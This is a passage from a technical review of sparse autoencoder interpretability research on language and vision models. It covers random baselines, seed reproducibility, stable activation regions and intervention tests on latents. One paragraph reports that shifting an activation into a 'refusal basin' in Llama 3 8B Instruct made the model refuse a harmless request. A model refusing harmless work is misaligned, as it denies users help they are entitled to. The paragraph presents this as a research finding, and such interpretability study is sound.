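The untrained SAEs had higher coverage in all six cases. The trained SAEs had higher $R^2$ and scored better on two measures of how well individual latents match individual concepts. On the bird photographs, an $R^2$ of 0.85 is less impressive when compared with the $R^2$ of an untrained SAE.

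Rocchi and colleagues suggest that random directions have higher coverage because they are more spread out. The median distance between decoder columns was 1.4142 in a random SAE, 1.3900 in one trained on birds and 1.4051 in one trained on ImageNet. For columns of length one, these distances correspond to cosines of 0, 0.034 and 0.013. These differences seem too small to explain a rise in coverage from 0.01 to 0.87. SAEs trained on ImageNet also had lower coverage than those trained on birds, even though the ImageNet columns were more spread out. However, the two datasets have different concepts, so this comparison isn't a clean test of the explanation.

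Cover's method of counting suggests another reason. The sums of decoder columns with non-negative weights form a cone. The cone fills the whole space unless all columns lie on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. If random columns are equally likely to point in a direction or its opposite, the chance that $m$ of them all lie on one side in $d$ dimensions is

$$\frac{1}{2^{m-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{m-1}{k}.$$

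This probability is exactly one half when $m = 2d$, and the SAEs in this experiment had twice as many latents as dimensions. The cone of an untrained SAE therefore had about an even chance of containing every direction, meaningful or not. Even when the cone does contain every direction, coverage can stay below 1 because the fitting procedure penalises large weights.

Coverage also grew with the size of trained SAEs. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it rose from 0.03 with 2,048 latents to 0.94 with 16,384, while the average alignment between individual decoder columns and concept directions fell slightly. Adding columns to a dictionary can never shrink its cone, so part of this rise may be unrelated to concepts. Comparing each trained SAE with a random SAE of the same size would show how much.

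### Frozen encoders and decoders

An untrained SAE is a weak baseline for tests that involve reconstruction, because none of it has been fitted to the data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses stronger baselines, in which one part of the SAE stays random while the rest is trained. The frozen-decoder version keeps random decoder columns. The soft-frozen version lets each column move but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. The frozen-encoder version keeps random encoder rows and learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

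The researchers trained these SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with 32 latents per dimension. The following results are for JumpReLU SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 of 73,728 latents active per token. Probing is the accuracy of the best single latent at identifying a concept, where guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether swapping latent values changes one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without changing others.

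| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the probing and editing scores come from different baselines, and neither baseline does as well on the other test. Across all models, layers and versions, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison had only three training runs per SAE, so the non-significant results do not show that the scores were equal.

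The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than its name suggests. A column can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept direction perpendicular to it, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a column can learn to align with a concept far more closely than it would by chance. When the researchers raised the minimum cosine with the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the possible cosine with a perpendicular concept direction to about 0.31, the editing score of another SAE design fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and its probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. These results show that an SAE can still score well with large errors in its decoder, but not that it could do so without learned directions.

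For tests of activation regions, the frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline because the other two versions learn their encoders, and therefore their regions. The researchers tested BatchTopK SAEs by asking a language model to describe latents and then predict from each description which texts activate the latent. These SAEs keep the highest scores across a whole batch of inputs during training and normally use a fixed threshold afterwards. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, but with a frozen encoder only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

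With a fixed threshold, every latent in both of these SAEs has a half-space as its region, so shape cannot explain why the language model could describe the learned regions accurately far more often than the random ones. Because 30% of random half-spaces also have a reasonably accurate description, a good description of a single latent is only weak evidence that the latent came from training.

Another problem with probing is that it picks the best of tens of thousands of latents. Among 73,728 random directions, the closest to a given concept direction has a cosine of about 0.09 with it, more than four times the typical value. A fair baseline must therefore search as many random latents as the real test does.

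The distribution of the random directions also affects the results. When researchers drew the frozen encoder rows from a distribution with the same covariance as the activation vectors, the JumpReLU version's editing score fell from 0.62 to 0.42 and its explained variance fell to about zero. A geometric comparison should therefore report results for more than one kind of random direction. For each trained latent, a researcher could draw several hundred random rows, set each threshold so that the random latent is active on the same share of tokens as the trained one, and compare graph convexity scores and margins. The trained latent's rank among its random counterparts would indicate whether its score is unusual.

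### Transformers with random weights

Random encoder rows still act on the activation vectors of a trained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, instead randomised the network and trained an ordinary SAE on it. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in five versions:

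- the trained model;
- a model with all weights replaced by Gaussian noise that has the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix;
- the same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at its input and output;
- the model as it was before training;
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector for every token, so that the same word looks different each time it occurs.

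They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on each version and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model described each latent from examples. It was then given texts with marked tokens and used the description to predict whether those tokens activated the latent.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was larger in small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that scores of a similar kind differed between trained and random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues also mention a study of chess models in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

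The descriptions of latents in random networks may well be accurate. A network with random weights still gives different vectors to different words, so an SAE can find a latent that fires only on "river". Heap and colleagues tested for such single-token latents by measuring the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens. The entropy is zero if a latent fires on only one token, and 3 bits if its activation is spread equally over eight. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. The latents of trained and randomised networks therefore respond to different things, but the description scores hardly reflect this.

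An SAE that scores well on a random network may still have found real structure. Heap and colleagues suggest that text may already be a sparse mixture of many signals, which a random network preserves or even amplifies. The SAE could then be describing a property of the text that the network did not have to learn. Researchers who want to study the network's learned computation need to subtract the structure that comes from the text.

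This experiment tested descriptions, not convexity. An equivalent test of convexity would involve training the same kind of SAE on a trained and a randomised network, with the same text, and comparing the graph convexity scores of latents that are active equally often. With ReLU SAEs, the Euclidean score would be 1 in both networks, so only TopK SAEs or the graph score could show a difference.

Random networks might do very well on such a test. If a latent fires only on "river", its active inputs probably form a tight cluster, because they all start from the same embedding. The nearest neighbours of each point would then mostly be other occurrences of "river", and shortest paths would stay inside the region. To test whether the trained network has convex regions for more abstract concepts, a researcher would also have to match the latents by entropy, or leave out those that fire on only a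 few different tokens.

### Retraining with another seed

A random seed determines an SAE's initial weights and can also affect the order of its training data. If a latent reflects structure in the activation vectors, one might expect it to reappear when researchers retrain the SAE with another seed. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) tested this in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* on the language model Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2. Their SAEs had 4,096 latents, 40 of them active per input. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the similarity of their decoder columns. They then measured the overlap between the codes, which is the number of pairs active in both SAEs divided by the number active in at least one.

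| Activations | SAE design | Average cosine of paired decoder columns | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.86 | 0.52 |

These values are far above chance. The best match for a random direction among 4,096 others in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.13. Two random sets of 40 latents would share fewer than one latent on average, an overlap of about 0.005. The high cosines also suggest that these SAEs moved far from their initial weights. If the columns in both runs had kept a cosine of 0.8 with independent random starting directions, the remaining component of each column would have length 0.6, and paired columns would typically have a cosine of at most roughly 0.36.

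The directions replicate across SAEs more reliably than the activations do. An overlap of 0.40 means that about 23 of the 40 latents active on an input have counterparts that are also active in the other SAE. The counterparts of the remaining 17 are inactive, even though their decoder columns may be nearly identical. Showing that a feature direction is stable therefore does not establish that its activation region is stable.

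Nelson and colleagues prove that even a perfectly stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. For example, suppose the decoder columns are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, and at most two latents can be active. The activation vector $(2,1)$ equals twice the first column plus the second, but it also equals the first column plus $\sqrt{2}$ times the third. Both codes use two latents and have the same reconstruction error, zero, so different seeds may lead to different codes.

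The most accurate SAE tested, which computes its code in several steps, reduced the reconstruction error on Pythia-160M from 0.166 to 0.148, but its overlap between seeds was only 0.38. Low overlap is weak evidence that the data has no true set of directions, because TopK SAEs reached an overlap of only 0.11 on synthetic data built from 4,096 known directions.

The AbsTopK results show that a latent can recur without having a convex region. AbsTopK keeps the scores with the largest absolute values. A latent that is active at one point is therefore also active at that point's mirror image through the encoder's centre, but it is inactive at the centre itself, so its region is not convex. On Pythia-160M, these latents still recurred more reliably than those of ordinary TopK SAEs. Treating the positive and negative sides as separate latents would remove this particular gap in the region.

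Whether two latents count as the same also depends on how researchers compare them. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) proves that the similarity of decoder columns and the similarity of activation patterns can vary independently, even if both SAEs reconstruct their inputs perfectly. Two latents can have identical columns and never be active together, or have perpendicular columns and activations that are always proportional.

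They also allow partial matches. Each latent has an energy, its average squared activation, and their method distributes this energy over the latents of the other SAE so that as much as possible goes to latents with similar activation patterns. A small penalty keeps the distribution from becoming too concentrated. In one pair of SAEs, a latent from each was most active on "mom", "dad" and "my". On texts about families, the method assigned 98.75% of the first latent's energy to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's energy. The second latent seems to cover most of what the first does and much else.

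Suvorikova and colleagues trained SAEs with 3,072 and 6,144 latents on three language models and found that weak latents accounted for a disproportionate share of the disagreement between seeds. When latents were ranked by energy, the strongest, which held half of the total, accounted for 16–29% of the disagreement, while the weakest, which held a tenth, accounted for 28–40%. An average over all latents can therefore understate how reliably the strong ones recur across seeds, so it would be useful to report each latent's recurrence alongside its geometric scores.

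Recurrence across seeds is better evidence than shape that a ReLU latent is not random, since every random encoder row produces a half-space but two independent random rows almost never point in the same direction. However, the recurring structure may come from the text rather than from anything the network has learned. Both SAEs learn from the same network and similar text, so a latent for a common word could recur under every seed because the word is common. Retraining SAEs on a network with random weights would help separate these explanations. Latents that also recur there probably reflect the text, while those that recur only in the trained network are better candidates for something the network has learned.

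## Interventions: does the region matter to the model?

Most of the evidence on SAE latents so far comes from recording activation vectors, which leaves open whether the model processes points inside a latent's region differently from points outside it. Later layers never receive the SAE's output. Even if we fed its reconstruction back into the network, crossing a ReLU latent's boundary would change almost nothing at first, because the latent's value is close to zero just inside the region.

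To find out what the model responds to, researchers replace an activation vector with a modified one, run the remaining layers and measure how much the output changes.

### Regions defined by the network's own neurons

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to find regions defined by the network itself. In a network with ReLU neurons, each neuron is either on or off. Neurons in the next layer switch at hyperplanes, and neurons in later layers switch at boundaries that bend where they meet earlier ones. These boundaries divide activation space into convex polytopes. No neuron switches within a polytope, so the rest of the network is a single affine function there.

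Each polytope has a spline code, a list that marks each neuron as on (1) or off (0). Neighbouring polytopes usually differ in one neuron, so they transform their inputs in similar ways. The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, which makes a single polytope too small to correspond to a concept. Black and colleagues suggest that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes with similar affine functions. Each polytope is convex by construction, like a ReLU latent's region, but a group of them need not be.

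One test of whether the boundaries follow differences in meaning is to divide the number of neurons that differ between two activation vectors by the distance between the vectors. In the image classifier InceptionV1, this density was higher between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but significant, and more robust in higher layers.

Another prediction held only in part: scaling an activation vector up or down should change the predicted class where boundaries are dense. Black and colleagues found a dense shell of boundaries between the vector and the origin in trained networks but not in untrained ones. But when they scaled vectors up, the class often changed where there were few boundaries. Boundary density counts every neuron equally, regardless of how much it affects the output, so later studies measured the output directly.

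### Where the output stays flat and where it jumps

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel took activation vectors from GPT-2 small after its first layer and rotated them in random directions, keeping their length constant. They measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after the rotation. For vectors from real text, the divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. For random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones, it rose immediately. Real activation vectors therefore seem to sit on plateaus where small changes barely affect the model's predictions.

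Heimersheim and Mendel had predicted these plateaus from theories of superposition, in which a network has to suppress interference between features. However, any model that works well must give similar predictions for many slightly different inputs, so plateaus alone are weak evidence for superposition or for a particular set of features.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved along straight lines between real activation vectors instead. They took the vectors $A$ and $B$ that two prompts produce at their last token after the first layer. They then ran the first prompt with $A$ replaced by a mixture of the two and measured

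$$d(\alpha) = \big\|F(A) - F\big(A + \alpha(B - A)\big)\big\|_2$$

at 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, where $F$ is the activation vector after the last layer. If the model responded in proportion to the change in its input, $d$ would rise in a straight line.

For the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the curve was flat near both ends, with a sharp jump between them. For two prompts that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts lie in separate stable regions and similar prompts in the same one. They compared only three pairs of each kind, and the contrast was weaker in larger models of the same family. They also divided each curve by its final value, so the curves don't show whether the total change was large or small.

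The jump itself is better established. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts and models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the curves were steeper in larger models and became steeper during training. They were close to straight in models with random weights, so the stable regions result from training. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, which many SAE studies use.

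These curves do not measure convexity. A convexity test needs pairs of points from the same region, but a jump between $A$ and $B$ shows that they lie in different regions. The test also needs a rule for how large a change in output counts as leaving the region.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, moved vectors along circles around the origin, which keeps their length constant, and recorded how quickly the output of a block of layers changed with the angle. They found a barrier between two real activation vectors, meaning a stretch of fast change with slower change on both sides. Random vectors with matching statistics generally had no barrier between them. Barrier height alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.996, depending on the model. The AUROC here is the chance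 that a randomly chosen real pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial one.

Some of these basins correspond to behaviour. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found two basins along a direction associated with refusing requests, one containing activation vectors from refusals and the other containing those from compliant answers. Moving the vector at a single token into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request. They found this direction by comparing average activation vectors for harmful and harmless requests, not by training an SAE.

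### Comparing the model's regions with SAE latents

If a latent's region matches one of the model's stable regions, the model's output should change slowly inside the region and quickly at its boundary. The most closely related experiments test the directions of SAE latents, not their boundaries.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how far they could rotate an activation vector before the output left its plateau. They compared rotations towards one candidate direction with rotations towards a mixture of two, and modelled the response to a perturbation $v$ as

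$$r(v) = g\Big(\sum_i c_i\,|f_i \cdot v|^p\Big),$$

where the $f_i$ are candidate directions, $c_i$ is the model's sensitivity to each, and $g$ is some function of the total. If $p = 2$ and two perpendicular directions have equal sensitivity, an even mixture leaves the plateau at the same perturbation size as either direction alone. If $p$ is larger, the mixture has to go further by a factor of $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$. The model is then more sensitive to the pure directions than to blends of them, as one would expect if it used those directions as features.

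They estimated $p \approx 2.3$ for directions built from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as gender. By the formula above, an even mixture would have to go about 5% further than a pure direction. Random directions and principal components, the directions along which activation vectors vary most, gave a $p$ of about 2. The decoder columns of SAE latents gave a value between 2 and that of the concept directions, which suggests that the model treats them only slightly differently from random directions. The SAE result comes from the 33 most active latents of one SAE on Gemma-2-9B, and it concerns decoder columns, whereas the encoder row determines where a latent is active.

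Earlier work on GPT-2 gives further reasons for caution. Heimersheim and Mendel found that the model was more sensitive to changes towards another real activation vector than to random changes. Heimersheim later lost confidence in this result because Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that the choice of random baseline might explain much of it. With their improved baseline, latents from sparser SAEs affected the output more than latents from denser ones, so a latent's influence depends partly on the sparsity the researcher chose.

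In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activation vectors by combining SAE latents. Vectors that imitated the statistics and geometry of real combinations behaved more like real activations, but they still lacked plateaus. A list of active latents evidently leaves out something the model responds to. It is still unknown whether the edges of plateaus coincide with the boundaries of latents.

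### Midpoints that resemble no real input

Experiments that interpolate along straight lines face an objection that also applies to the Euclidean convexity score. Suppose each activation vector is a sum of $k$ features at strength 1, with perpendicular directions. If two inputs have no features in common, their midpoint is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in S} d_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \in T} d_j ,$$

where $S$ and $T$ are the two sets of features. It contains $2k$ features at half strength. If real inputs typically have about 100 active features, a vector with 200 weak ones may resemble nothing that the network has ever processed. The midpoint is also too short, with a length of $\sqrt{k/2}$ instead of $\sqrt{k}$. Moving along a circle corrects the length, but halfway along the arc there are still $2k$ features, each at a strength of about 0.71.

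The objection matters most when later layers determine whether a point belongs to a region, as in the tests of class regions. If both endpoints share the feature that defines the class, the midpoint keeps it at full strength. But suppose a network recognises vehicles by either wheels or wings. Halfway between a car and a plane, both features are at half strength, and neither may be strong enough for the network to respond. The class would fail the test because the midpoint is unrealistic, even though the network might classify every real vehicle correctly.

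For a ReLU latent, unrealistic midpoints cannot change the Euclidean score, which is 1 whatever the inputs are. They can lower the score of a TopK latent. Suppose the latent has a pre-activation of 1 at both endpoints and ranks $k$th at each. The other $k-1$ active latents at each endpoint have pre-activations of 3 there and 0 at the other endpoint. At the midpoint, these $2(k-1)$ latents have pre-activations of 1.5 and the first latent still has 1, so for any $k$ above 1 it is no longer in the top $k$. Its inactivity at the midpoint comes from mixing two unrelated inputs and need not mean that it responds to two separate concepts.

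The experiments on stable regions suggest that the problem is less severe than it seems. Along the path between two endpoints, the output often stays close to that of one endpoint and then switches to that of the other. If midpoints were meaningless to the network, we might expect erratic output along most of the path. Finlayson and colleagues also found that artificial vectors behave more like real ones as they pass through further layers. The network may therefore correct unrealistic inputs. If so, a convexity test that relies on later layers measures this correction as well as the shape of the region.

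One reply is to use the graph convexity score, whose paths pass only through the activation vectors of real inputs, but this needs a much larger sample. If the data varies in $r$ dimensions, halving the distance between neighbours takes about $2^r$ times as many points, or about 1,000 times as many for $r = 10$. Rare latents also require large samples. If a latent is active on one token in 10,000, getting 1,000 active examples takes a sample of 10 million tokens, which has about 50 trillion pairwise distances.

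Using only real inputs also means we can't control which features change. Two neighbouring inputs can differ in many features at once, so a difference in their outputs may not come from the latent under study. A compromise would be to interpolate only between close neighbours in the graph. They probably share most of their features, so the points between them would be more realistic than the midpoint of two unrelated inputs.

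### Do activation patterns predict effects?

Researchers can also remove or amplify a latent's contribution and see whether the effect matches what its activity suggests. Removing the contribution is not the same as moving the activation vector out of the latent's region. Subtracting $a_i d_i$ from $x$, where $d_i$ is now the latent's decoder column, changes the score of an active ReLU latent from $a_i$ to

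$$a_i\,(1 - w_i \cdot d_i).$$

If $w_i \cdot d_i$ is 0.8, the new vector has a score of $0.2\,a_i$ and still lies inside the region. Experiments of this kind therefore test whether the latent's contribution matters without testing whether its boundary does.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing a latent has the same effect in different contexts. They used three SAEs with about 65,000 latents each on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For up to 64 contexts per latent, they ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction with and without the latent, and recorded the difference in the logits, the model's scores for each possible next token. If the latent had one consistent effect, these differences would point in roughly the same direction.

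Such latents were very rare. The table shows results for latents that an automatic method selected as useful for changing which country the model associates with a city, and includes only those with at least eight usable contexts.

| SAE design | Latents analysed | One consistent direction | Other low-dimensional pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 (0.06%) | 14.0% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 (1.2%) | 36.3% |
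| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 1,750 | 6 (0.3%) | 30.3% |

All 7,715 ReLU latents have a convex region with a flat boundary, but only five of them had a single consistent effect. Most of the others had diffuse effects or fit none of the patterns the researchers looked for. The researchers always changed the activation vector along the latent's decoder column, so the variety in effects arose in later layers. The number of latents that fit each pattern depends on the thresholds the researchers chose.

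A latent can matter to the model without having a consistent effect. Hoang and colleagues also selected latents that were active on at least 90% of the examples in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. For one task, in which the model had to learn arbitrary labels for groups of words, removing nine TopK latents reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. But across all tasks and SAEs, only three of 239 selections had one consistent direction. This makes sense for a latent that helps with copying, because it has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

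*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a more general reason why activity may not predict effects. Recorded activation vectors show how the output varies along the directions in which real inputs differ, but an intervention can move a vector in a direction that never varies by itself in the data. Suppose two coordinates are always equal on real inputs and the output depends only on the second. The first coordinate then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect.

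The same reasoning applies to graph convexity scores and margins, which depend only on recorded activation vectors. On all real inputs, two networks could produce identical vectors at one layer and identical outputs, yet respond differently to an intervention. Every latent would get the same scores in both networks. This reasoning does not apply to a Euclidean score that runs intermediate points through the later layers, because computing that score is an intervention.

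Guo and colleagues tested how large the gap is on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with eleven tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. They compared two ways to predict what happens to the probability of the right answer when someone changes a latent. One was a linear regression of the output on the latent's activity. The other, called attribution, multiplies the planned change by the model's gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a small change in each coordinate:

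$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)\big],$$

where $H$ contains the activation vectors for a prompt, $\Delta$ is the change, and $F$ is the output.

For latents selected by a feature-importance method, attribution's median estimate of the effect was only 2.8–4.6% of the regression coefficient. When the researchers removed single latents, attribution correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases with a non-zero effect, depending on the model, compared with 17–35% for regression. Regression used only the latent's activity at the last token, so it predicted no change for latents that were active only earlier in the prompt. The researchers counted these cases as errors, so the low figures do not mean that regression usually predicts the opposite effect.

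Gradients are reliable only for limited changes. When the researchers added a latent's decoder column at the latent's maximum observed activation, attribution still predicted the direction of nearly all effects correctly. At five times that strength, the attribution estimate was off by more than half its own size for most latents.

Good descriptions do not guarantee useful interventions either. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE's interpretability by how well a language model could use descriptions of its latents to predict when they would activate. They also steered the models by amplifying latents, and had a language model judge whether the resulting text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent.

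The two scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau_b$) of 0.298. If we ignore ties, this means that in about 65% of pairs, the SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better for steering. The correlation was highest, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised the average steering score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.328 on a scale from 0 to 2. The correlation between interpretability and the percentage improvement was $-0.069$, which is indistinguishable from zero. They take this as a sign that interpretability is irrelevant for the most effective latents. But the percentage improvement tends to be larger for SAEs that started with low scores, and they did not correlate interpretability with the final scores. The result therefore leaves open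 whether more interpretable latents are better for steering among those selected.

### A test at the latent's boundary

A more direct test, proposed here, would measure whether the output changes more when an activation vector crosses a latent's boundary than when it moves equally far elsewhere. For future work, Giglemiani and colleagues suggest a related check of whether there are thresholds below which the model does not respond to changes in a latent's activation.

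For a ReLU latent, a researcher would choose a real activation vector $A$ at which the latent is inactive and a nearby real vector $B$ at which it is active. Because the score is linear, the path from $A$ to $B$ crosses the boundary exactly once, at

$$\alpha^* = \frac{z_i(A)}{z_i(A) - z_i(B)}.$$

If the score is $-1$ at $A$ and $3$ at $B$, the crossing is a quarter of the way from $A$ to $B$. The researcher would divide the path into 50 equal steps, measure the change in output over each, and divide the change over the step containing the crossing by the average change per step.

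Suppose the output changes by 0.1 in each of five consecutive steps and by 0.01 in each of the other 45. The average is 0.019, so the ratio is about 5.3 if the crossing falls within those five steps and about 0.5 if it does not. If the crossing were equally likely to fall at any step, regardless of where the output changes most, the ratio would average 1 over many paths. An average well above 1 would suggest that the latent's boundary follows a division in the model's behaviour.

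However, crossings are unlikely to be spread evenly along the paths. A latent that is rarely active may have a strongly negative score at $A$ and a barely positive one at $B$, which puts the crossing close to $B$. The baseline should therefore be a set of random half-spaces whose boundaries cross the paths at similar positions. Many other latents change between $A$ and $B$, and any of them could cause the jump. Repeating the test along the latent's decoder column would better isolate its contribution, but the resulting vectors might be less realistic.

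The jump might also come at a consistent distance inside the boundary. This would not be surprising for a latent such as the one for Arabic script, whose values barely above zero occur mostly on other text. If the output regularly jumped where the latent's value reached 4, a threshold of 4 would describe the model's behaviour better than the SAE's threshold of zero.
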